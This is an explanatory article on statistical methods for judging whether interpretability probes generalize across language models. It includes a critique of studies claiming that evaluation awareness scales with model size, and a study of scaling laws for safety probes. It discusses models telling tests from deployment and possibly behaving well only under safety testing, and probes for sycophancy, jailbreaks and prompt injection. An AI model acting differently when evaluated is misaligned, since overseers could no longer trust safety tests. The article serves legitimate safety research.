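# Statistical rigor in claims that interpretability methods generalize across models

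## What it means for an interpretability finding to hold across models

Interpretability research studies what happens inside AI models, today mostly large language models. Researchers look for the internal quantities that carry a piece of information, or for the parts of a network that do a particular job. They usually work out a finding on one model, repeat the analysis on a few others, sometimes a dozen, and then write that the finding generalizes across models. That phrase can mean at least five things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

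Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. A psychologist tests a sample of people in order to learn about people in general. An interpretability researcher tests a sample of "model instances", by which Trott means a particular architecture with particular starting parameters, trained on a particular dataset. Researchers have a hard time specifying the population behind that sample, though, and it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would even look like. (Trott also lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models could correspond, so "the same finding" needs a definition too.)

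### A probe for false statements

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers updates the vectors in turn. These vectors are the model's activations. The layers also add information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so the vector at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

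Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish false statements from true ones. The researcher collects statements with known answers ("The capital of Australia is Canberra", "The capital of Australia is Sydney"), runs the model on each, and saves the last token's activation vector at one chosen layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the saved vectors. A linear probe computes the score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and w and b are fitted during training. If false statements outside the training set get high scores and true ones get low scores, the activations carry information that distinguishes the two.

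Marks and Tegmark gave this kind of probe its best-known form in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), and concluded that language models "at scale" represent the truth of a statement linearly. One worry is that the wording of the statements could be enough to predict whether they are true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this with a classifier given only the words. Trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish-English translations, it has chance accuracy (0.49). The published probes reached 0.97 on both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, so both models represent something beyond wording. But the same comparison includes a probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, and its results differ between the two models, which differ mainly in size. Its accuracy is 0.07 on the 13B model, where it gets nearly every statement backwards, and 0.55 on the 70B, which is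 close to chance.

A probe's weights can't be moved directly from one model to another, because 4,096 weights fitted to Llama-3.1-8B have no meaning in a network with different activation vectors. The recipe for making the probe can hold across models, and researchers test this by refitting the probe in the new model and checking whether it works again. The choice of layer is part of that recipe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on the simplest factual statements separate true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 on. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 rank nearly every true-false pair in the wrong order, and the problem goes away only in the middle layers. So a researcher who fixes the layer in advance is testing a different recipe from one who looks for the best layer in each new model.

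A model family is a set of models from one developer and generation that share a design and much of their training data, usually in several sizes. Two random seeds can also affect the results. The pretraining seed fixes the random choices made in training the model itself, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. The probe seed fixes the random choices made in fitting the probe to a finished model. Refitting the probe with a new seed takes seconds, but changing the pretraining seed means training the whole language model again.

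### Measuring how well the probe works

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain this interpretation in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*.

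Suppose a probe that looks for falsehood gives three false statements (the positives) scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true statements scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each false statement with each true one makes nine pairs. The false statements at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three true ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than the true ones at 0.3 and 0.2. The false statement therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A tie counts as half, so if the last false statement had scored 0.3, the total would be 7.5 out of 9, or 0.83.

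Other test statements would have given another number. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for the standard error, the typical size of that error. With A for the AUROC, n₁ positives and n₀ negatives:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) )

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. One can count both in the data, or use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which Hanley and McNeil found to depend little on how the scores are distributed. For A = 0.70 with 200 positives and 200 negatives, Q₁ is 0.538, Q₂ is 0.576, and the standard error is 0.026. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.75, and halving the standard error would take four times as many statements.

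Much of the literature compares two probes, and researchers nearly always score both on the same statements. An odd or ambiguous statement tends to hurt both probes, so their errors are correlated and partly cancel in the difference. Treating the errors as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty. With a correlation r between the two errors, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂). If each probe has a standard error of 0.026 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.037, and an AUROC gain of 0.04 is only about one standard error from zero. If r is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.016, and the same gain is about two and a half standard errors from zero.

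Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that their sample sizes did not suit comparisons on the same cases, and followed up with *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), which uses a table to find the correlation between the two areas. The test most people now use comes from *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988). For each probe, it calculates the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative. It then estimates the correlation from how closely the two probes' shares vary together across items, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. A paired test can detect a real difference with far fewer statements, but its result still applies only to two probes on one model.

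### Five claims in one phrase

For the false-statement probe, the five claims and their populations are:

| Claim | Example | Population |
|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | The probe works in Llama-3.1-8B | That model alone; only the statements are a sample |
| Most models have it | The probe works in most open language models | A set of models with a stated boundary, such as open models from 1 to 70 billion parameters |
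| The average is positive | The new probe has a mean AUROC gain above zero | The same kind of set, plus a rule for weighting models or families |
| It follows a law in model size | AUROC rises with the logarithm of the parameter count | Models across a range of sizes that are otherwise alike |
| It will appear in the next model | The probe will work in the developer's next release | Models that do not exist yet |

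One model is enough to show that a finding holds in some model, but testing many models doesn't automatically show more than that. Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain scans. They would train a classifier on each person's scans, use a t-test to check whether the average accuracy across people was above 50%, and take a positive result to mean that the effect was typical. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, showed that this doesn't follow. Noise can push a measured accuracy below chance, but the true accuracy can't be below chance, because information can't be negative. The average true accuracy can therefore equal chance only if everybody is exactly at chance, and rejecting that possibility shows only that some people have the effect. In their simulations, the test could be significant with high probability even when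 only a small minority had it.

The same argument applies to a table of AUROCs from a dozen models, as long as each probe is tested on the kind of statement it was trained on. It fails when a probe is tested on a new kind of statement, because the true AUROC can then be below chance. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a truth direction to affirmative statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and got an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The second figure is far below chance and isn't noise. The true gain in AUROC can also be negative, so the average gain is at least a meaningful quantity to estimate.

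A positive average gain may still be a poor guide to most models. Suppose a new probe scores 0.20 higher than the old one in three models and 0.03 lower in seven others. The average gain is about 0.04, although the new probe is worse in most of the models.

For a claim about most models, Allefeld and colleagues recommend estimating the share of the population that has the effect. If a share g of all models has the effect and measurement noise is negligible, the probability that 11 random models all show it is g¹¹, which drops below 5% once g is under 0.76. Eleven successes out of eleven therefore support the claim that at least about three quarters of models have the effect. This assumes that the 11 models are independent random draws from the population, but researchers generally test the models that they can download and run.

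In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 11 models to tell correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The models range from 124 million to 14 billion parameters and come from what the researchers count as five families. The AUROC ranges from 0.80 to 0.97, so the effect exists in every model they tested. The mean is 0.905, with a standard deviation of 0.054 between models.

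The table doesn't show whether model size, age or family accounts for the differences in AUROC. The correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of the parameter count is 0.83, but the three lowest scores all belong to GPT-2 models, a family from 2019 that also includes the three smallest models in the set. Without them the correlation is 0.22, and the model with the highest score has 3 billion parameters.

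In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. That is a reasonable reading, but success did not always increase with model size, since the probes worked on four topics in both Llama-3.1-8B and the larger but older Llama-2-13B. They also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a threshold that a probe with no real signal passes about half the time.

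Forecasting the next model is the hardest of the five. If one treats the 11 models of Cho and colleagues as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average AUROC runs from 0.87 to 0.94. The 95% prediction interval, which should contain the value for one new model, runs from 0.78 to 1.03. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the assumption of a bell curve is rough, but the difference in width is real. Adding more models would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval would still have to cover the actual spread between models. A new release may also have a different architecture or a new kind of training, in which case it belongs to a different population and neither interval applies to it.

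### Four sources of variation

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 example used CT scans of 109 patients, all rated by a single reader. The area under the ROC curve was 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032. The standard error describes how much the area might change with another 109 patients, but not with another reader, because the data had only one.

A probe's measured AUROC on one model can differ from the average over all models because of the test items, the probe seed, the pretraining seed, and the model itself (its architecture, size and training data). If these act independently, their variances add up, and more test items reduce only the variance that comes from test items. Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 and the true standard deviation between models is 0.05, which is close to what the table of Cho and colleagues suggests. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, the test items add a standard error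 of 0.016, and the typical gap between one model's measured score and the average over models is 0.052. With a hundred times as much data, 20,000 of each, the gap falls only to 0.050. Someone with one model also has no way of knowing whether the standard deviation between models is 0.05, 0.01 or 0.20.

The probe seed is the easiest of the four to vary, and the variation it causes is often small. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of syntax probes in seven models, with three probe seeds each. The largest standard deviation across seeds in any model is 0.064, while the models' average accuracies range from 0.57 to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.16. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 test items. With that many items, sampling of the test set alone would give an accuracy of 0.80 a standard error of 0.058. Reporting the spread across probe seeds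 is good practice, but a small spread shows only that the result is stable when the probe is refit.

Repeating pretraining with new seeds takes much more compute, so the evidence comes from small models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, that differed only in starting weights and data order. They distinguish a claim about one artifact, the particular copy tested, from a claim about the procedure that produced it. In one experiment, they trained small classifiers on each copy's frozen activations to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was similar across copies, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation between the classifiers' gender bias and real employment figures ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with a single copy could have reported a strong bias or almost none, and the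 accuracy would not have shown that the result depended on the copy.

Sellam and colleagues also show that leaving a source of variation out of an analysis can lower the p-value. They compared two ways of reducing the bias, one of which lowered the correlation by 0.064 more than the other. When they resampled both the pretraining seeds and the 60 occupations in the test, the difference was not clear (p = 0.132). On the same data, p fell to 0.005 when they held the occupations fixed and resampled only the seeds, and to 0.053 when they held the seeds fixed and resampled only the occupations.

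*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, and so were probes for grammar, sentiment and topic. The study identified two outlier runs, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss. Seeds with similar accuracy still differed in their answers to individual questions. Their agreement settled around 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most large models have only one public pretraining run, so nobody outside the developer can tell an effect of the seed from an effect of the design.

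A standard way to get error bars is the bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the test items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this holds the trained models fixed, so the interval reflects variation between sets of test questions but not between training runs. The paper estimates the variance between seeds from the training conditions with several runs and adds it to the conditions with only one. This assumes that the variance is the same in every condition, but it's better than setting the missing variance to zero.

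### When the data points are not independent

All the standard errors above assume independent items, meaning that one item's result carries no information about another's. Interpretability data often violate this assumption badly. Bogdan, a neuroscientist working on interpretability, demonstrated this in a 2025 LessWrong post using a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B. Bogdan had the model answer 50 exam questions, saved the layer-10 activations at every token (more than 10,000 vectors), and used a linear classifier to identify which response each token came from. The classifier was right over 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Bogdan wondered whether the result was a mistake, but a different type of classifier was still right 65% of the time.

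Suppose a probe uses each token to predict whether the model's final answer will be wrong. If tokens from the same response appear in both the training and test data, the probe can score very well by matching test tokens to that response's label, without detecting anything about error. Keeping each response entirely on one side of the split, or using only one token per response, prevents this. Cho and colleagues kept all answers to a question together for this reason, and Vicidomini did the same with each pair of true and false sentences.

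A clean split protects the score, but the error bar can still be too small when the test set contains groups of related items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this on ordinary language model benchmarks. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, as if the benchmark had about a ninth as many questions. In MGSM, which repeats each math problem in many languages, the ratio was 1.9.

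Models cluster too. Among the 11 models of Cho and colleagues, the eight that aren't GPT-2 have a standard deviation of only 0.019, about the same as the spread reported within a single model. So nearly all the variation between models in that table is the difference between GPT-2 and the rest. The three GPT-2 models share a developer, a design and a training set, so they are closer to one observation of that difference than to three. In statistical terms, the table's effective number of models, meaning the number of independent models that would carry as much information as these related ones, is below 11.

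## Does evaluation awareness grow with model size? A scaling claim and its retest

Testing whether an effect follows a law in model size requires models that differ only in size, but most families have only a few sizes, so studies tend to pool several families. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, shows how this can go wrong. A model with this ability could behave well in a safety test and differently afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law, and that the law can be used to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such law in a similar analysis of other models.

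### What the probes measure

Both studies use a method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, in which Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation, once with the answer "yes" filled in and once with "no". In each layer, they averaged the activations at the answer token for each version and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the probe for that layer. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of the probe with each token's activation and averaged over the tokens.

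The test prompts came from a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) that has labels for evaluation and deployment. The probe at layer 23 of 80 reached an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584.

So "evaluation awareness" in these studies means that a linear probe can separate test prompts from deployment prompts. This is weaker than it sounds, because the two kinds of prompt also look different. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a somewhat different probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. When Devbunova had another model rewrite the user requests in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations separated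 the prompts better than any other model's, answered correctly 51% of the time, which is chance. (It gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts, so this may partly be a failure to follow instructions.)

### The original study

Chaudhary and colleagues describe 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built the probes from 203 contrast prompts by Nguyen and colleagues and tested them on 400 SAD items. For each model, they kept the layer whose probe had the AUROC farthest from 0.5 in either direction, and plotted that distance against model size.

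The checkpoints they list for the main analysis add up to ten, not 15:

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Google | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8, 70 |
| Phi-3 | Microsoft | 3.6, 14 |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 20 |

The other five are presumably from a fifth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which Chaudhary and colleagues tested but moved to an appendix.

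A trend can't be measured in a family with only one model size, and with two sizes, a rise and a fall are about equally likely even if size has no effect. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a curve, but Chaudhary and colleagues call its largest model, Gemma-3-27B, an outlier in the plot of scores by layer, where it departs from the family's pattern.

Pooling the families doesn't solve this. All the models below 3 billion parameters are Gemma 3, and the only one above 27 billion is a Llama, so the two ends of the trend line differ in family as well as size. GPT-OSS-20B's place on the size axis is also unclear, since it uses only about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. Its score also depended on the chat template, the text that marks the user's and the model's turns. Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates, and the default gave a substantially higher score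 than the other two. They sensibly took this as a reason to use each developer's default, but it also means that formatting alone can move a model up or down the plot.

### The retest

Manek tested 11 models: six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. The table gives the AUROC of each model's best layer and that layer's relative depth, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The standard errors come from Hanley and McNeil's formula with 200 test prompts and 200 deployment prompts.

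| Model | Best AUROC | Standard error | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.026 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.023 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.023 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.026 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.024 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.027 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.028 | 0.30 |
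| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.026 | 0.43 |

As model size increases, the AUROC rises, falls and then partly recovers in Qwen 2.5, and falls at every step in Gemma 2. In Llama 3.2, the smaller model scores far higher than the larger one.

Some of these differences are larger than the noise from the test items. AUROC drops by 0.102 between Qwen 3B and 7B. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is 0.035, which makes the drop about three standard errors (p = 0.003). Correcting for the fact that this is the largest of the five changes between neighboring Qwen sizes raises p to about 0.016. The drop from 14B to 32B is only 0.024, or 0.7 standard errors, and could easily be noise. From the smallest Qwen to the largest, which is 64 times its size, AUROC rises by 0.019, about half a standard error.

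Gemma 2 has a clearer trend. The fall from 2B to 27B is 0.170, or 4.6 standard errors, though the last step, from 9B to 27B, is only 1.9 standard errors. DeLong's paired test would suit these comparisons better because all the models answered the same 400 items, but it requires each model's score on each item.

The retest doesn't show that evaluation awareness declines with size either. Across the 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of the parameter count is −0.55, with p = 0.08 even if models from the same family are treated as independent.

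The same arithmetic applies to Chaudhary and colleagues, who used the same benchmark and number of items. At AUROCs around 0.7 to 0.8, two of their models have to differ by about 0.07 before the gap exceeds two standard errors. They plot a smoothed trend line, but in the text they don't report the power law's exponent or an interval around it. A power law also has to fail at some size, because an AUROC can't be more than 0.5 above or below chance.

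Manek's Qwen results also show how misleading it can be to compare only two model sizes from a family. The six Qwen sizes form 15 pairs, and the larger model has the higher AUROC in seven of them and the lower in eight. A study with only two of these sizes would have reported growth or decline depending on which two it included.

### Why the retest is not an exact replication

The two main analyses have no model in common. Manek's results for Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 can therefore refute a law that is supposed to hold across families, but they can't show that Chaudhary and colleagues measured Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1 wrongly. The full studies overlap only in Qwen 2.5, where both found no increase with size and both found that layer 2 was the best layer of the 32B model.

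The two studies may also have averaged over different tokens. Manek left out the special token that marks the start of the text, but Chaudhary and colleagues don't mention doing so. That token's activation is the same for every prompt and is often very large. If it is included, it counts for more in the average of a short prompt than of a long one, so the score partly measures prompt length.

A more important difference is how the two analyses treat polarity, meaning which kind of prompt gets the higher scores. The probe comes from answer tokens, but the score is an average over all the tokens of a prompt, and Manek points out that the sign of that average has no fixed meaning. Chaudhary and colleagues measure how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, so 0.2 is as good as 0.8. Manek reports the highest AUROC, so a layer at 0.2 could never be the best.

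Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, applied the same kind of probe to 36 model variants and reported both the best layer's AUROC and the average over layers. In 12 variants, the average is below 0.5 although the best layer is well above it, so many layers must rank the prompts in the opposite order. Part of the fall in Gemma 2 might disappear if Manek's analysis counted such layers. But a probe built to point from "not a test" to "a test" should give test prompts higher scores. If the ranking reverses from layer to layer, it's doubtful that the probe detects awareness of testing, and counting both directions hides this problem.

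### What choosing the best layer adds

Nguyen and colleagues chose their layer on the same SAD prompts they used to report the AUROC, and both later studies did the same. This creates selection bias, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to chance.

The bias can be calculated for a model with no signal. With 200 items per class, such a model's AUROC in each layer has a standard error of 0.029. Its average distance from 0.5 is 0.023 even in a single layer, because errors in either direction count as distance. The largest distance averages 0.063 (2.17 standard errors) among 20 independent layers and 0.077 (2.67 standard errors) among 80.

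Larger models usually have more layers. In Chaudhary and colleagues' set, the smallest Gemma 3 has 18 and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. The search therefore tries more layers in larger models, which raises the expected score even if no model has any signal.

The layers aren't independent, though, because neighboring layers have similar activations and therefore similar errors. If 20 layers carried as much information as 5 independent ones, and 80 layers as much as 10 independent ones, the expected distances would be 0.045 and 0.054. The gap between the shallow and the deep model would then be about 0.01.

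That is too little to produce the whole trend. The AUROC for Nguyen and colleagues' 70B model was 0.316 away from 0.5, and the distances in Manek's table run from 0.086 to 0.373. The bias would also push Gemma 2's trend upward, since its models go from 26 layers to 46, but its AUROC falls. The bias does matter for weak results. The best of 46 independent layers with no signal would be about 0.07 from 0.5, and Gemma-2-27B is only 0.086 from it. The bias can matter for strong results too. If ten independent layers all had a true AUROC of 0.75, the best of them would measure about 0.79 on average. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the layer on half of the items and reporting the AUROC on the other half, or allow for it with a permutation test that repeats the search over layers.

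Besides noise in the test items, such a search can pick up differences in vocabulary and format between test and deployment prompts, so a direction that has nothing to do with testing may still separate them. Manek's result for Qwen 14B looks like a case of this. The model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step, which is where a model combines information from different tokens. At the first layer, each activation is therefore the model's stored vector for that token, regardless of the surrounding text. The answer token is the letter A or B, so the probe can only be the direction between the vectors for those two letters. If the layer numbering in the paper is exact, this direction separates test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.754, and that separation can hardly reflect evaluation awareness.

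It also complicates Manek's main finding, that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. The position of the best layer is noisy when several layers score about the same. For Gemma 2 9B, Manek found the best layer at the very end of the network, while Nayan and colleagues found it at layer 4 in both versions they tested.

### Leaving out Qwen

Chaudhary and colleagues disclosed that they had left out Qwen 2.5 and put its results in the appendix. The small Qwen models had unusually high scores, the scores did not increase with size, and the best layers came late in the network. They attributed this to contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data may have included benchmark material, and cited earlier reports of contamination in Qwen models.

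This decision is a problem because Chaudhary, Su and colleagues made it after seeing that Qwen didn't fit. In the abstract of a blog post about their study, *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, they still wrote that they would examine the Qwen and Llama families, so Qwen was part of the original plan. They also kept Gemma-3-27B in the analysis, even though its best layer was layer 3, much like Qwen 32B's at layer 2.

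An exclusion like this can make it much easier to confirm a hypothesis by luck. Suppose size has no effect, so each family is equally likely to show a rise or a fall. Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Qwen 2.5 are the four families with more than one size. If the researchers had chosen the first three in advance, the chance that all three would rise is one in eight, or 12.5%. If they may drop one family that doesn't show a rise, they need only at least three rises out of four, and the chance is five in 16, or 31%.

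Contamination could still have justified excluding Qwen, but the evidence for it is weak. According to Manek, the earlier reports concerned mathematics benchmarks, not SAD. Contamination also doesn't explain the pattern well, because larger models generally memorize more of their training data, but the small Qwen models scored unusually high.

Manek tested in two ways whether the models had memorized SAD. In the first, each model was given the first 60% of 50 questions and had to continue each one, and Manek scored how closely the continuations matched the real text on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were between 0.114 and 0.158 in all 11 models, each with a standard error of about 0.02, and Qwen did not stand out. The second test compared how predictable the SAD prompts and a similar set of prompts were to each model. Memorization should make the SAD prompts more predictable, giving a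 ratio below 1, but the ratios ran from 1.18 to 6.31.

The continuation check is fairly good evidence against word-for-word memorization. The ratio check is weaker because the SAD prompts may be harder text, in which case a model could have seen them and still have a ratio above 1, and because the comparison prompts partly overlap with the SAD prompts. Qwen 32B has the lowest ratio. Manek also notes that neither check can rule out a more general familiarity with writing about AI evaluation. Still, these results give no reason to exclude Qwen in particular, and a claim about open models in general has to account for it. At the least, the main figure should have shown the trend with and without Qwen.

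### A third set of models

The results of Nayan and colleagues come closest to settling the question. They tested the probes on a subset of SAD, using 36 variants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The correlation between a variant's best AUROC and the logarithm of its parameter count is −0.05. The fitted slope is −0.006 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.03. The true uncertainty is larger because many variants are versions of the same model. These models show no sign of a general increase, but none is as large as Llama-3.1-70B.

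The comparison is more mixed for individual families. The Llama 3.2 results closely match Manek's, with the instruction-tuned versions (those further trained to follow requests) scoring 0.860 at 1B and 0.696 at 3B. The results differ for Gemma 2, where Manek found a clear fall from 2B to 9B, while Nayan and colleagues found a small rise in the instruction-tuned models (0.687 to 0.707) and a larger one in the base models (0.675 to 0.755). Manek identifies the models only by family and size, so the two studies may have used different versions.

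The Gemma 3 results offer some support for Chaudhary and colleagues, who used instruction-tuned models. On SAD, the instruction-tuned models' scores rise from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B. The base models don't follow this pattern (0.761, 0.773 and 0.696). The instruction-tuned models don't follow it either when Nayan and colleagues test them on Devbunova's prompts, which separate a prompt's format from its purpose (0.745, 0.673 and 0.728). The increase may be real for the instruction-tuned models on SAD, but it seems to depend on the training stage and the test prompts.

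Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, cite the scaling claim as an established result and again use distance from 0.5, this time for six models. They also asked the models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. In the models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In the two largest models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, about 60% did, and the other reasons included recognizing known benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its activations. But if small and large models do rely on different cues, a single curve of AUROC against size doesn't measure the growth of one ability.

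## Predicting probe error on larger models: a study of 20 models

Chaudhary and colleagues drew one trend line through several model families. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) also looked for a scaling law across model sizes, but they fitted each family separately and tested the fits on larger models they had held out. Wu is at the University of Washington and Wei is at Anthropic. Their work is meant to help developers, who have to refit safety probes for every new model and would like to know beforehand how well the probes will work and how many labels they need.

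### The datasets and the probes

A learning curve is only visible if the probe starts out performing badly, and on many publicly available safety datasets it starts out performing well. Wu and Wei trained a classifier that only counts words on 14 such datasets, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00. They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "Marine Corps" is false. The six tasks are to detect false statements, agreement with a user's false claim (sycophancy), policy violations, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, and harmful requests hidden in material that an AI agent reads.

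The study tested 20 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, from five families. It used two types of probe. The first is a linear probe on the last token at a single layer. The second, CC++, reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. The study trained each probe with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to one million, using three probe seeds for each number.

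Each dataset has 36,000 test examples, half of them positive. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.0017 for an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.02 or more for most models in the evaluation-awareness studies. The true standard error is higher for some datasets, such as the prompt-injection test set, which consists of 1,800 pairs in ten wrappings each. Even if the ten copies of a pair carry no more information than one, the standard error is only about 0.005.

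### The two laws

Wu and Wei plot the probe's error, E = 1 − AUROC, on a logarithmic scale. AUROC can't exceed 1, so its curve flattens as probes improve, even when each doubling of model size removes the same share of the remaining error. For example, if each doubling multiplies the error by 0.86, a probe with an error of 0.18 gains 0.025 in AUROC from one doubling, but a probe with an error of 0.065 gains only 0.009. This trend looks like saturation on a plot of AUROC but is a straight line when error and model size are both on logarithmic scales.

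The size law describes the error with plenty of labels:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

The law is error = A × N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error of a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls. For the CC++ probe on true and false statements, fitting the law to the seven Qwen 2.5 models gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. The largest model has 72.7 billion parameters, so the law gives it an error of 0.15 × 72.7^(−0.22) = 0.058, or an AUROC of 0.942. The measured error is close, at 0.056, but this model was one of the seven used in the fit.

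The label law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

With no labels the error is at chance, 0.5, and with many labels it approaches the floor E(N). The constant B, here 3,400, determines how quickly the error approaches the floor, and larger models need fewer labels to get equally close to theirs. For Qwen 2.5 7B, with 7.62 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the floor is 0.096 and D√N is about 27,600, so 3,400/31,000, or 11%, of the distance from chance to the floor remains. The law therefore gives an error of 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11 = 0.14.

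The measured learning curve doesn't reach 0.15 until about 16,000 labels, so the law is too optimistic in this case. Across all the Qwen 2.5 measurements on this task, the label law is typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115. The size law fits much better, with every model within 0.012 of the line.

### A shared form with separate constants

The table gives the constants for the CC++ probe on true and false statements. The last column shows, for each family, how many predictions for larger models Wu and Wei could test across all six tasks and both probes.

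| Family | Sizes | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | B | Predictions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 404 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.79 | 1,252 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 3,427 | 48 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 2,848 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 1,449 | 0 |

Making a model eight times bigger cuts the error by 57% at the Qwen 3.5 rate but by 19% at the Ministral 3 rate. Wu and Wei therefore claim only that the form of the laws is general. The constants have to be estimated for each family, and Wu and Wei say that a few sizes of a new family must be probed before the laws can predict the error at the next size.

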